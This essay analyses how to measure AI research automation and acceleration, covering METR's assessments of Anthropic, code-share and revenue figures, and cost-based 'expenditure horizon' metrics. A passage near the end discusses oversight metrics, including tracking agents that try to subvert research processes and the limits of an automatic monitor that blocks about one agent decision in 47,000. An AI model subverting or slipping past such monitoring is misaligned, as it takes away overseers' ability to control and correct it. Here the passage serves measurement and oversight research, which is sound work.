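Taking logarithms can straighten an exponential curve, as with the chess ratings, but according to Ord it can't remove a singularity. If a quantity passes every limit by a certain date, its logarithm does too, though more slowly. The same holds for any two measures if neither can grow without limit unless the other does.

This result partly answers the objection that capability has no interval scale. Whether progress is accelerating depends on how the scores are spaced, but whether there is a singularity is the same on every scale that ranks the systems in the same order and has no upper limit. Unfortunately, a finite record can show acceleration on a given scale, but it cannot establish whether there is a singularity.

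Two measures of the same performance can also disagree about a singularity if one of them has a maximum. Engineers often describe reliability by the mean time between failures. Suppose an AI system's error rate falls steadily from 10% to zero over ten months:

| Month | Share of tasks done correctly | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 |
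| 9.9 | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100% | infinite |

As the share of correct tasks rises in a straight line to 100%, the number of tasks per failure grows toward infinity. In the tenth month the system stops making mistakes on these tasks, which is not an extraordinary change. Ord calls this kind of infinity a coordinate singularity, a term from physics. The first mathematical description of a black hole contained an infinity at the hole's edge, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from their choice of coordinates.

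METR's time horizon, whose doubling time has shortened in recent years, resembles a mean time between failures. A model with an infinite horizon would complete tasks like those in METR's suite with perfect reliability, whatever their length. It might still be unable to learn from a few examples or keep learning on the job. Another model could be far more capable, for instance if it solved much harder problems with less compute. Ord adds that the horizon measures a duration, not a speed, so a very long horizon doesn't necessarily lead to very short generation times.

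Measures of efficiency can also rise while capability stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either compute or algorithmic quality, whichever is smaller. Better algorithms therefore help only as long as there is enough compute to use them. With 100 units of compute, raising algorithmic quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer buys more compute.

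### When growth is good evidence of capability

When a sound measure of capability rises, capability has risen, whatever the cause. If AI systems can do the same tasks to the same standard with a tenth of the resources, they have improved, whether the gain came from people, chips or earlier AI systems. Although Big Lab's fast growth was misleading about its feedback, it was excellent evidence of its capability, because the two laboratories started level and Big Lab stayed ahead for 36 years.

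The cause of the growth matters for what happens next. Suppose the reported cost of completing a set of tasks falls tenfold in a year:

| Cause | Are the systems more capable? | What happens if staff and compute stop growing? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips became cheaper | No | Costs keep falling only if chip prices do |
| The testers switched to easier tasks | No | The fall ends with the switch |
| The developer added staff and compute | Yes | Progress continues but slows down |
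| AI feedback with R above 1 | Yes | Progress speeds up until R drops below 1 |

Growth therefore shows which of two systems is more capable if both started at the same level and testers used the same tasks, prices and conditions throughout. If the starting levels differ, we need to compare the levels themselves. To forecast progress, we need the levels and growth rates as well as the inputs, the strength of the feedback and the generation time.

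A randomised trial could measure the feedback directly. A developer would give some research teams a newer model and others an older one, with equal staff and compute, and compare their progress. Suppose the newer model does the fixed tasks 10% more cheaply and its teams make improvements 8% faster. If earlier records show that every 10% improvement makes further progress 12% harder, R is 8/12, or about 0.67. The trial would have to count only improvements that reach the next system, so that the result includes both χ and a. The 12% would be harder to establish, because the developer would have to separate the growing difficulty of research from researchers' growing help from AI in those records.

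Ord suggests that governments might require leading developers to report their generation times. Release dates are a poor substitute, because developers use new models in their research before releasing them. Cunningham and colleagues most want three kinds of company data: how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the laboratories, how research spending is split among people, data and different uses of compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

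Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that current data, mostly benchmark results, may not reflect how far companies have automated AI research. They propose tracking how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital. These figures would show whether AI has taken over enough of the work for strong feedback to be plausible, though they would not give R either.

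## Developers' measures of AI doing AI research

Anthropic and OpenAI have started publishing figures on how much of their own research AI systems do. Most of these figures count work, such as lines of code or finished tasks. Anthropic has also tried to measure whether its models are improving faster as a result, and METR spent eleven weeks at the company in the autumn of 2026 studying the same question. METR estimated that the models were improving about twice as fast as before, a much smaller gain than Anthropic's staff report in their own output.

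### Code written by Claude

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. Before the coding agent Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The count covers lines of production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Company leaders who put the share at 90% or more also include scripts and experimental code.

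A share cannot exceed 100%, so this measure will soon stop rising whatever happens to the pace of research. The same share can also go with very different changes in output. If an engineer still writes 100 lines a day and Claude adds 400, Claude's share is 80% and output has grown fivefold. If the engineer instead writes 20 lines and Claude writes 80, the share is still 80% but output hasn't grown.

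Anthropic therefore also reports the number of lines merged per engineer per day, which stayed constant from 2021 to 2024. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines as in 2024. If people had typed the fifth of those lines not traced to Claude, they would be typing 1.6 times as much code as an engineer used to merge, which is unlikely now that they have Claude. The untraced lines include automatically generated code, and the tracing has gaps, so Claude's true share is probably well above 80%.

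Anthropic calls the eightfold figure almost certainly an overstatement of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated what it would imply for a researcher's total output if a line of code were still worth as much as before 2025. All the economic models he considered gave a gain of more than twofold from coding agents alone. In a simple model of this kind, research output is code raised to the power 1/3 times everything else raised to the power 2/3, so eight times as much code doubles research output. But if agents write twice as many lines as people for the same function, the real increase in code is fourfold, and research output rises by only 59%. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

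A large increase in coding can also produce a much smaller increase in finished software. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. One likely reason is that software has to pass through other steps before release. If coding takes half the time needed for a release and becomes ten times as fast, the release still takes 55% of the old time. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic encountered it when human review became a bottleneck as its engineers merged more code.

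### Tests of research skill

Anthropic gives every new model the same exercise, which is to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible without failing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

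Mythos Preview's speed-up multiple is 17 times Opus 4's. Opus 4 cut the running time by 67%, and Mythos Preview cut it by 98%. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Comparing models on identical code is more useful, as is comparing them with people. In under a year, Claude went from slightly below what a researcher achieves in half a day to far above it.

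This exercise fixes the goal in advance, but researchers also have to decide what to try. Anthropic collected 129 moments from working sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64%.

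The rise is informative, but a score above 50% doesn't mean Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic picked moments where the researchers had chosen badly. In another 127 moments, where the person's choice was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If ordinary research contained equal numbers of both kinds of moment, the best model would win about 42% of the comparisons.

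In a larger trial, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model only matched its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it matched a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week, and the agents reached 97% in 800 combined hours. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

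### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype index that covers all its AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, AI would have to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it with no human involvement.

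Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work, including that 26%, was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5. Ghaffary's headline, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, is a little strong, because a person still sets and supervises every task that Claude leads.

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models rated the tasks. Those models might rate Claude's contributions generously. The share could also change if Anthropic switched to a newer model as the rater, even if the work stayed the same. People, or models from other companies, could check the ratings by rating a sample of the same tasks.

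The index can also make steady change look sudden. Suppose Claude's autonomy varies across tasks along a bell curve and rises at the same constant speed on every task. If the share of tasks above the AL4 line goes from 1% to 26% in six months, it reaches 85% after another six months and 99.7% after six more. The share gains 25, 59 and then about 15 points, although autonomy rises steadily throughout.

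The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't measure research speed. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude presumably speeds up the AL3 work as well, but the index doesn't measure by how much.

### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and still set the company's research priorities. OpenAI's next target is an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028.

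More than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours required human intervention, according to Help Net Security. If the same proportion applied at the 35% success rate that OpenAI estimated for such tasks in October, the agents completed fewer than 18 in 100 without help. Whether such agents qualify as an intern depends on how much failure and supervision an employer would accept. Tasks that needed frequent human intervention would probably count as AL3 on Epoch AI's scale.

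### Asking the researchers

The fourfold productivity gain that Cunningham and colleagues used is the median estimate from a March 2026 poll of 130 employees from Anthropic's research teams. It compares output with Mythos Preview to output without any AI, on projects respondents would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. By October, staff who used the most capable internal model reported an average gain of about 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

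Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* sets out a strict reading of the fourfold claim, under which Anthropic would be just as well off if it lost all AI assistance but its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely.

A 2025 randomised trial by METR gives reason to distrust such estimates. In the trial, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

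The tools in that trial dated from early 2025, and METR's follow-up with later tools pointed towards a speed-up. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considered these data weak because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back tasks on which they expected it to help a lot. The experiment therefore probably missed part of the benefit.

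METR also runs surveys, which METR (2026) describes as a flawed but useful complement to other evidence. It says they are cheap to run, but that respondents find it hard to answer quantitative questions accurately. In its survey on AI use, METR asks separately how much faster people work and how much more value they produce, because the two answers can differ widely. For example, in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of errors at Anthropic, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. No one would have spent four years on those fixes, so they were probably worth much less than four years of an engineer's usual work.

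METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, citing its sample size, the framing and coarseness of its questions, and METR's own research on how badly people answer such questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before automating all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* repeated these objections after taking account of changes Anthropic was expected to make. It covers only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not Mythos Preview.

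METR gave the October polls little weight too. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff had answered them with little effort, and that METR did not think individual gains would speed up the whole company equally. Even if an answer of 12 were accurate, making staff 12 times as productive with the same compute would raise research effort only 2.3-fold, using the earlier powers of 1/3 for labour and 2/3 for experimental compute.

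### Has progress doubled in speed?

Anthropic's most direct test is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. In the system cards (technical reports) that accompany its new models, Anthropic measures this pace with the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It compares the index's recent slope with an earlier one. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, progress is 1.9 times as fast. The comparison assumes that the AECI is an interval scale, and Lewis disputes that the ECI is one.

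The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the speed-up from AI below 2. Benzinga (2026) noted that the company was less confident in this assessment than before, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured increases in ability. The private version, which METR also read, gave a central estimate of just under 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought that number was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report. Both "less than two" and "about two" describe 1.97 correctly, but "less than two" suggests that the figure is comfortably below the threshold.

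METR concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates" the acceleration in AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

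The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which appeared in September, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff also had scores for newer models that Anthropic had not released, and these raised the estimate to 1.9. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the results of other ways of doing the calculation:

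| Calculation | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from the AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Range across alternative analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

On the main estimate, Anthropic made about as much progress in the year from October 2025 as in the two years before it. METR suggests two possible reasons why the figure is lower for all developers combined. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, making the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

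METR also warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like an acceleration. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks that a program or language model can grade, and not to messier work.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

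METR also looked for causes of the acceleration other than AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far.

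A pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old pace of 1. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it added 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. The same calculation gives about 1.2 and 2.6 at the ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3. The total acceleration is close to 2, but the part due to AI is more likely below 2 than above it. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless reads the evidence and Anthropic's policy as implying that the company has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The estimates are too uncertain to settle whether it has.

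The answer also depends on the baseline. A slope ratio compares the present with the past, whereas the August report compared research with what it would be without AI. If ideas were getting harder to find and progress without AI would have slowed to 0.8 times its old pace, a measured pace of 1.6 times the old one would already be twice what people could have achieved without AI.

Outsiders can't check the 80% in detail because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, acknowledged the problem in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a road map. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own and promised a report with Anthropic's analysis. METR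 accepted no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, and its researchers disagreed among themselves about parts of the assessment. The estimate is better evidence than a company's claim about itself, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement.

### A higher level or a faster pace?

Naam argues that AI capability rose in 2026 but the rate of progress did not keep increasing. The released models partly support this view, and thezvi concedes that someone looking only at them could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace.

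A one-time jump in an index can look like an acceleration. Suppose an index rises by 10 points a year, jumps once by 8 points, and then continues at 10 points a year. In the year of the jump it gains 18 points, so progress appears to be 1.8 times as fast as usual, but the next year's gain is back to 10 points.

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives two reasons to expect a one-time jump rather than a continuing acceleration. Anthropic had lagged behind on the index and may simply have caught up. It may also have increased training compute by an unusual amount, at a rate it could not sustain. Mythos costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests that the model is about five times as large. Todd also considers that the acceleration could continue if models are learning general skills for carrying out long tasks, or if AI is making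 Anthropic's researchers much more productive. He did not believe at the time that higher researcher productivity explained the jump.

METR's later data weaken the case for a single jump. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and including the newest scores raised the estimated speed-up instead of lowering it towards 1. The finding about training compute is also evidence against larger training runs being the main cause of the whole acceleration. But these models all come from one company and a period of only a few months.

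The data are still compatible with part of Naam's argument. The pace of progress could have doubled once and then stayed constant. Even a doubling caused entirely by AI would not show that feedback had passed the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

Anthropic's case for further acceleration is that most AI progress is incremental, and Claude is good at incremental work. Researchers enlarge something, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Even if Claude never learned to choose research directions well, each person could direct far more of this work than before. METR saw no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would seriously obstruct progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in that conclusion. Anthropic already faces a limit, since its staff now generate far more ideas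 and projects than the company can pursue.

### Measures that companies could add

Most of the published figures measure how much work AI does and how fast its capabilities grow. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, many of which would also track whether people can still oversee the research. They define the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight the work needs and the oversight it receives. Faster research can widen this gap because it produces more code and experiments to review, even if AI makes no more errors per line than people do.

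To track the gap, Chan and colleagues propose that companies record how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, what its agents have permission to do, and how often agents try to subvert the process. Their most laborious proposal is to review finished work and count the errors that reviewers missed. They would also compare safety teams with capabilities teams, using separate surveys and tests, because AI might speed up safety research less. Data on headcount and how compute is distributed would help show how far automation has gone in practice.

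Anthropic's September figures cover part of this list. During one week in July, safety work used about 6% of the compute for AI research and about 12% of the compute for AI-driven research. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reach a person.

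These numbers measure how much monitoring there is, but not how well it works. A monitor that blocks one action in 47,000 may be catching nearly every harmful action or only a small fraction of them. To find out which, Anthropic would have to estimate how many the monitor missed, for example by having people examine a random sample of the actions it let through.

Some of the missing figures are commercially sensitive, as the redactions in METR's report show. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for metrics such as compute distribution, capital share and subversion incidents, possibly as industry-wide totals. Outside organisations could estimate headcount and compute from public sources, and build software that records how researchers spend their time.

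## Money as a measure: revenue, prices and the cost of an improvement

Counts of code and finished tasks leave out what the work cost. An agent that makes a program 1% faster is a poor bargain if its chips and tokens cost more than paying a person to do the same work. Salaries, chips and tokens can all be measured in money, so researchers use it to compare what people and AI systems spend on the same improvement, and to track the price of a given ability. Investors look at how much customers pay.

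### What a 1% speed-up costs

METR (2026), in a post on the "expenditure horizon", compared what people and AI agents spend to improve the same program. The program comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

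METR first estimated the human cost. Two prolific contributors recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together brought a 9.8% improvement, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also used a language model to estimate the hours from the code changes, which gave 10 hours per 1% across the records since January 2025. The model's estimates were more than a third too low for the six records with known times, so METR scaled the figure up to about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 per 1%, which METR rounds to $2,500.

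The true cost could be much higher, because one contributor also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking about and discussing ideas. Spread over that person's 18 records, this adds 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours that the six records took on average. The cost also depends on whose work is counted. Improvements borrowed from other projects took about two hours per 1%, and original ones took about eight times as long, because other people had already done most of the research behind the borrowed ones.

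METR then had six AI models work alone on the program, starting from a record set in March 2026. Each run could cost up to $10,000 over five days, including chips. In earlier trials that started from an older record, some models had reused later improvements that they knew from their training data.

The expenditure horizon is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. The horizon was zero for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, because their apparent gains vanished when METR repeated the measurements. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 made the program about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, whereas spending $10,000 on people would have made it 4% faster at the estimated rate. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and rejected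 the rest mostly because it was too brittle.

The horizons depend heavily on the human cost:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumption changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold, and at the lowest value GPT-5.5 has the longer horizon. The size of the speed-ups is a more reliable measure because it doesn't depend on an estimate of human effort.

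METR also counted the cost of chips for the agents but not for the people, who had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs. But cheaper experiments would hardly change the result. If Opus 4.8's costs fell by 80% and it still found no improvement larger than 1.5%, its horizon could rise only to about $3,750, which is what a 1.5% improvement costs when people make it.

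### Agents that pick the low apples

A team can't simply rerun an agent that wins on small budgets and collect the same gain again. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain this by treating possible improvements as apples on a tree. A robot picks quickly but reaches only the low apples, while a person picks slowly and reaches all of them. Let s be the share of apples within the robot's reach, A and H the money spent on the robot and on people, and a and h the rates at which each finds apples. Then

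apples left = s · e^(−aA − hH) + (1 − s) · e^(−hH)

The first term is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high ones, which only people can reach. Suppose the robot reaches 30% of the apples and finds them ten times as fast per dollar (a = 1 and h = 0.1, with spending in thousands of dollars):

| Spending | Apples picked by the robot alone | Apples picked by a person alone |
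|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| $3,000 | 28.5% | 25.9% |
| $5,000 | 29.8% | 39.3% |
| $10,000 | 30.0% | 63.2% |

The robot's expenditure horizon is about $3,400, but a sensible owner would switch to a person much earlier. Once the owner has spent about $1,350 on the robot, the next dollar buys more apples from a person. By then the robot has picked 22% of the apples. Paying a person to pick those apples would have cost about $2,510, so the robot has saved its owner about $1,160, or roughly a third of the horizon.

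After the switch, the person picks the same fraction of the remaining apples per dollar as before. The robot therefore causes a jump in progress but doesn't change the later pace, whereas the usual models of AI-assisted research predict a lasting acceleration. Someone who measured growth during the jump and extended the trend would greatly overestimate later progress. In March 2026, for example, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an agent to improve a small model's training code. In about two days it tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time to reach GPT-2's level by about 11%. Karpathy had not found these improvements himself, but it is hard to predict from them what the agent would find in the next two days.

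Each new AI model can reach higher, so progress comes in jumps, which may look like smooth growth if releases are frequent. In the apple-picking model, progress sustains itself only if the apples that one generation picks increase the next generation's reach by more than the last increase. That depends on how many improvements lie just above the current reach, which nobody has counted. Cunningham and Shetty's calibration is loose, since they value what agents could add to well-studied problems in March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one passage and around a month in another.

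METR's runs fit a pattern of early gains followed by a plateau, but The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that they did not include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. *Infrathon* (2026) tests newer models on speeding up the software that AI systems run on. It compares one long run with the best of several short runs that use the same total chip time. If agents ran out of ideas early, the long run would have no advantage. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did better with the long run in nine of twelve comparisons, including all four that involved whole systems. On single operations, the smallest pieces of this software, the best of four short runs did slightly better on average. The plateau therefore seems to come early on small problems and later, if at all, on large ones.

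Newer models have also overtaken people on some research tasks. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), the model under test chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran them. At least two human experts attempted each of the eight tasks under the same limits. Opus 5.5 matched the best expert's result with 2.3 times less chip time (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its runs cost about one thirtieth as much as the experts'. The tasks give quick and clear feedback, which much of AI research lacks. Where an agent beats people at every budget, the two cost curves never cross, so the expenditure horizon no longer exists.

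### Fixed score or fixed budget

*TasteVal* gives two very different growth rates for the same models. The chip time that the best models needed to reach a given score, relative to the experts, halved every 14 months until December 2025 and has halved every 3.0 months since. Their final score, also relative to the experts, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period.

METR (2026), in an overview of ways to measure an agent's ability, distinguishes between measuring the expenditure needed to reach a fixed score and measuring the score reached with a fixed expenditure. The two methods give different results when extra spending adds little to the score. Suppose each doubling of compute adds 5 points to a model's score. A successor that scores 10 points higher on the same budget can reach the old score with a quarter of the compute. If the first model scored 100, the successor is four times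 as good when the score is fixed, but 10% better when the expenditure is fixed. Both figures are valid, but a developer who wants cheaper research cares about the factor of four, and one who wants a better final result cares about the 10%.

Price indices for AI usually hold performance fixed, and they have fallen fast. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of tokens from models good enough to reach a given benchmark score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Later that year, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and co-authors, 2025) estimated that a given level of benchmark performance becomes 5 to 10 times cheaper each year. The paper also stresses that the best available performance keeps getting more expensive.

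When prices fall this unequally, an index's result depends heavily on how it combines tasks. Suppose two tasks each cost $10, and a year later one costs 10 cents and the other $5. A customer who needs both pays $5.10 instead of $20, so the combined price has fallen about 4-fold. The individual prices have fallen 100-fold and 2-fold, which gives a geometric mean of about 14-fold, and an analyst who reported only the faster fall could claim 100-fold.

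The unit matters as well. Customers pay for tokens but want finished work, and newer models often use many more tokens on a task. The expected price of a completed task is the cost of one attempt divided by the chance of success, as long as the customer can recognise a failure and try again. An invented example shows how the measures can disagree:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $5 |
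| Tokens per attempt | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Price per attempt | $2 | $10 |
| Chance of success | 20% | 80% |
| Expected price per completed task | $10 | $12.50 |

The price per token has halved, but the cost per attempt has risen fivefold and the cost per completed task has risen 25%. The customer may still prefer the new model, because someone has to check the results and the old model fails four times for every success.

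Even with one unit and one set of tasks, the result can depend on the period chosen. Zhu (2026) found that the trend in the price per completed task changes sign with the length of the window. This can happen when prices fall sharply and then rise slowly. If a task costs $8, $2, $3 and $4 in successive years, its price has halved over the whole period but doubled over the last two years. A price trend, like METR's doubling time, therefore means little without its start date.

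### Wages as the yardstick

AI can stay as competitive with people even as the cost per task rises, because the tasks are also getting longer. Ord points out that if task length and cost both triple each year, the cost of AI relative to human labor stays the same. But if cost grows faster than task length, part of the growth in METR's time horizon comes from spending more relative to task length.

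Redwood Research argues that this has not happened. At their 50% time horizon, current frontier models complete tasks for roughly 3% of what people would cost, and the percentage has not increased as the models improved. At that ratio, a person paid $150 an hour would cost $150 for a one-hour task and $1,200 for an eight-hour task, while a model would cost $4.50 and $36. This is consistent with the NanoGPT runs, where agents became more expensive than people after a few thousand dollars. The 3% applies to tasks with a definite end that a model can reach about half the time, whereas the speedrun has no end and rewards continued improvement.

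### Revenue

Revenue depends on what customers choose to pay for, not on which tests a researcher selected. Anthropic's figures became public when the company prepared to sell shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* covers the period up to June 2026, and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* adds the third quarter:

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss |
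|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $551 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | $2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $693 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $567 million |

US rules require the annual accounts in such a filing to be audited but not the interim ones, so the two rows for 2026 are probably unaudited. The company's net losses are far larger, at $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. About $72 billion of that is an accounting charge caused by investors valuing Anthropic more highly, so net profit is a particularly bad measure of progress here.

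Anthropic's revenue grew 112-fold between 2023 and 2025, but revenue growth doesn't directly measure how much more capable Claude became. Anthropic mostly charges by use, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, so its revenue is roughly the number of customers times average use per customer times price. The number of customers that brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months rose from about 950 to 11,900 in a year, and existing customers increased their spending about ninefold. Better models probably caused much of this growth, but some of it would have happened with unchanged models, as more firms learned to use them. Because Anthropic charges by use, a model that needs fewer tokens for the same work also brings in less money unless demand grows.

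The growth rates of revenue and capability can also move in opposite directions for a while. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 145% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third, while METR estimated in its October assessment that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

One could instead divide the growth in revenue by the growth in inputs. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about 13 times what it had been a year earlier, and its spending on compute and infrastructure was 4.3 times as high. The ratio of the logarithms is about 1.8, but it can't be read as an elasticity showing high returns to compute, because the models, prices and number of customers also changed. Some of the compute also went into training models that will earn money only later.

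OpenAI's figures are less certain, because they come from unnamed people and accounts of an investor presentation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* bases its third-quarter figure on one person's account, and $10 billion a quarter would amount to $40 billion a year. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in late September that annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. OpenAI told investors that month that it was about $50 billion, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the company's $50 billion figure had not changed two months later.

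A figure based on one recent month can exceed the quarterly total even when both are correct, because a growing company earns most in its most recent month. The iXBT article also says that Anthropic counts all sales through cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, one method gives $100 and the other $80. Comparing each company with its own past avoids this problem as long as the company doesn't change its method.

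### Is money the least bad scale?

The argument for measuring AI progress in money is that customers, rather than the designers of an index, decide how much each skill counts, for example by paying for help with coding instead of mathematics. Prices also reflect qualities that tests miss, such as whether a model follows instructions or needs constant checking. Dollars also allow different expenses to be compared directly. METR therefore considers expenditure the most informative basis for comparing agents with people, since an AI company has to choose which of them to spend its next dollar on.

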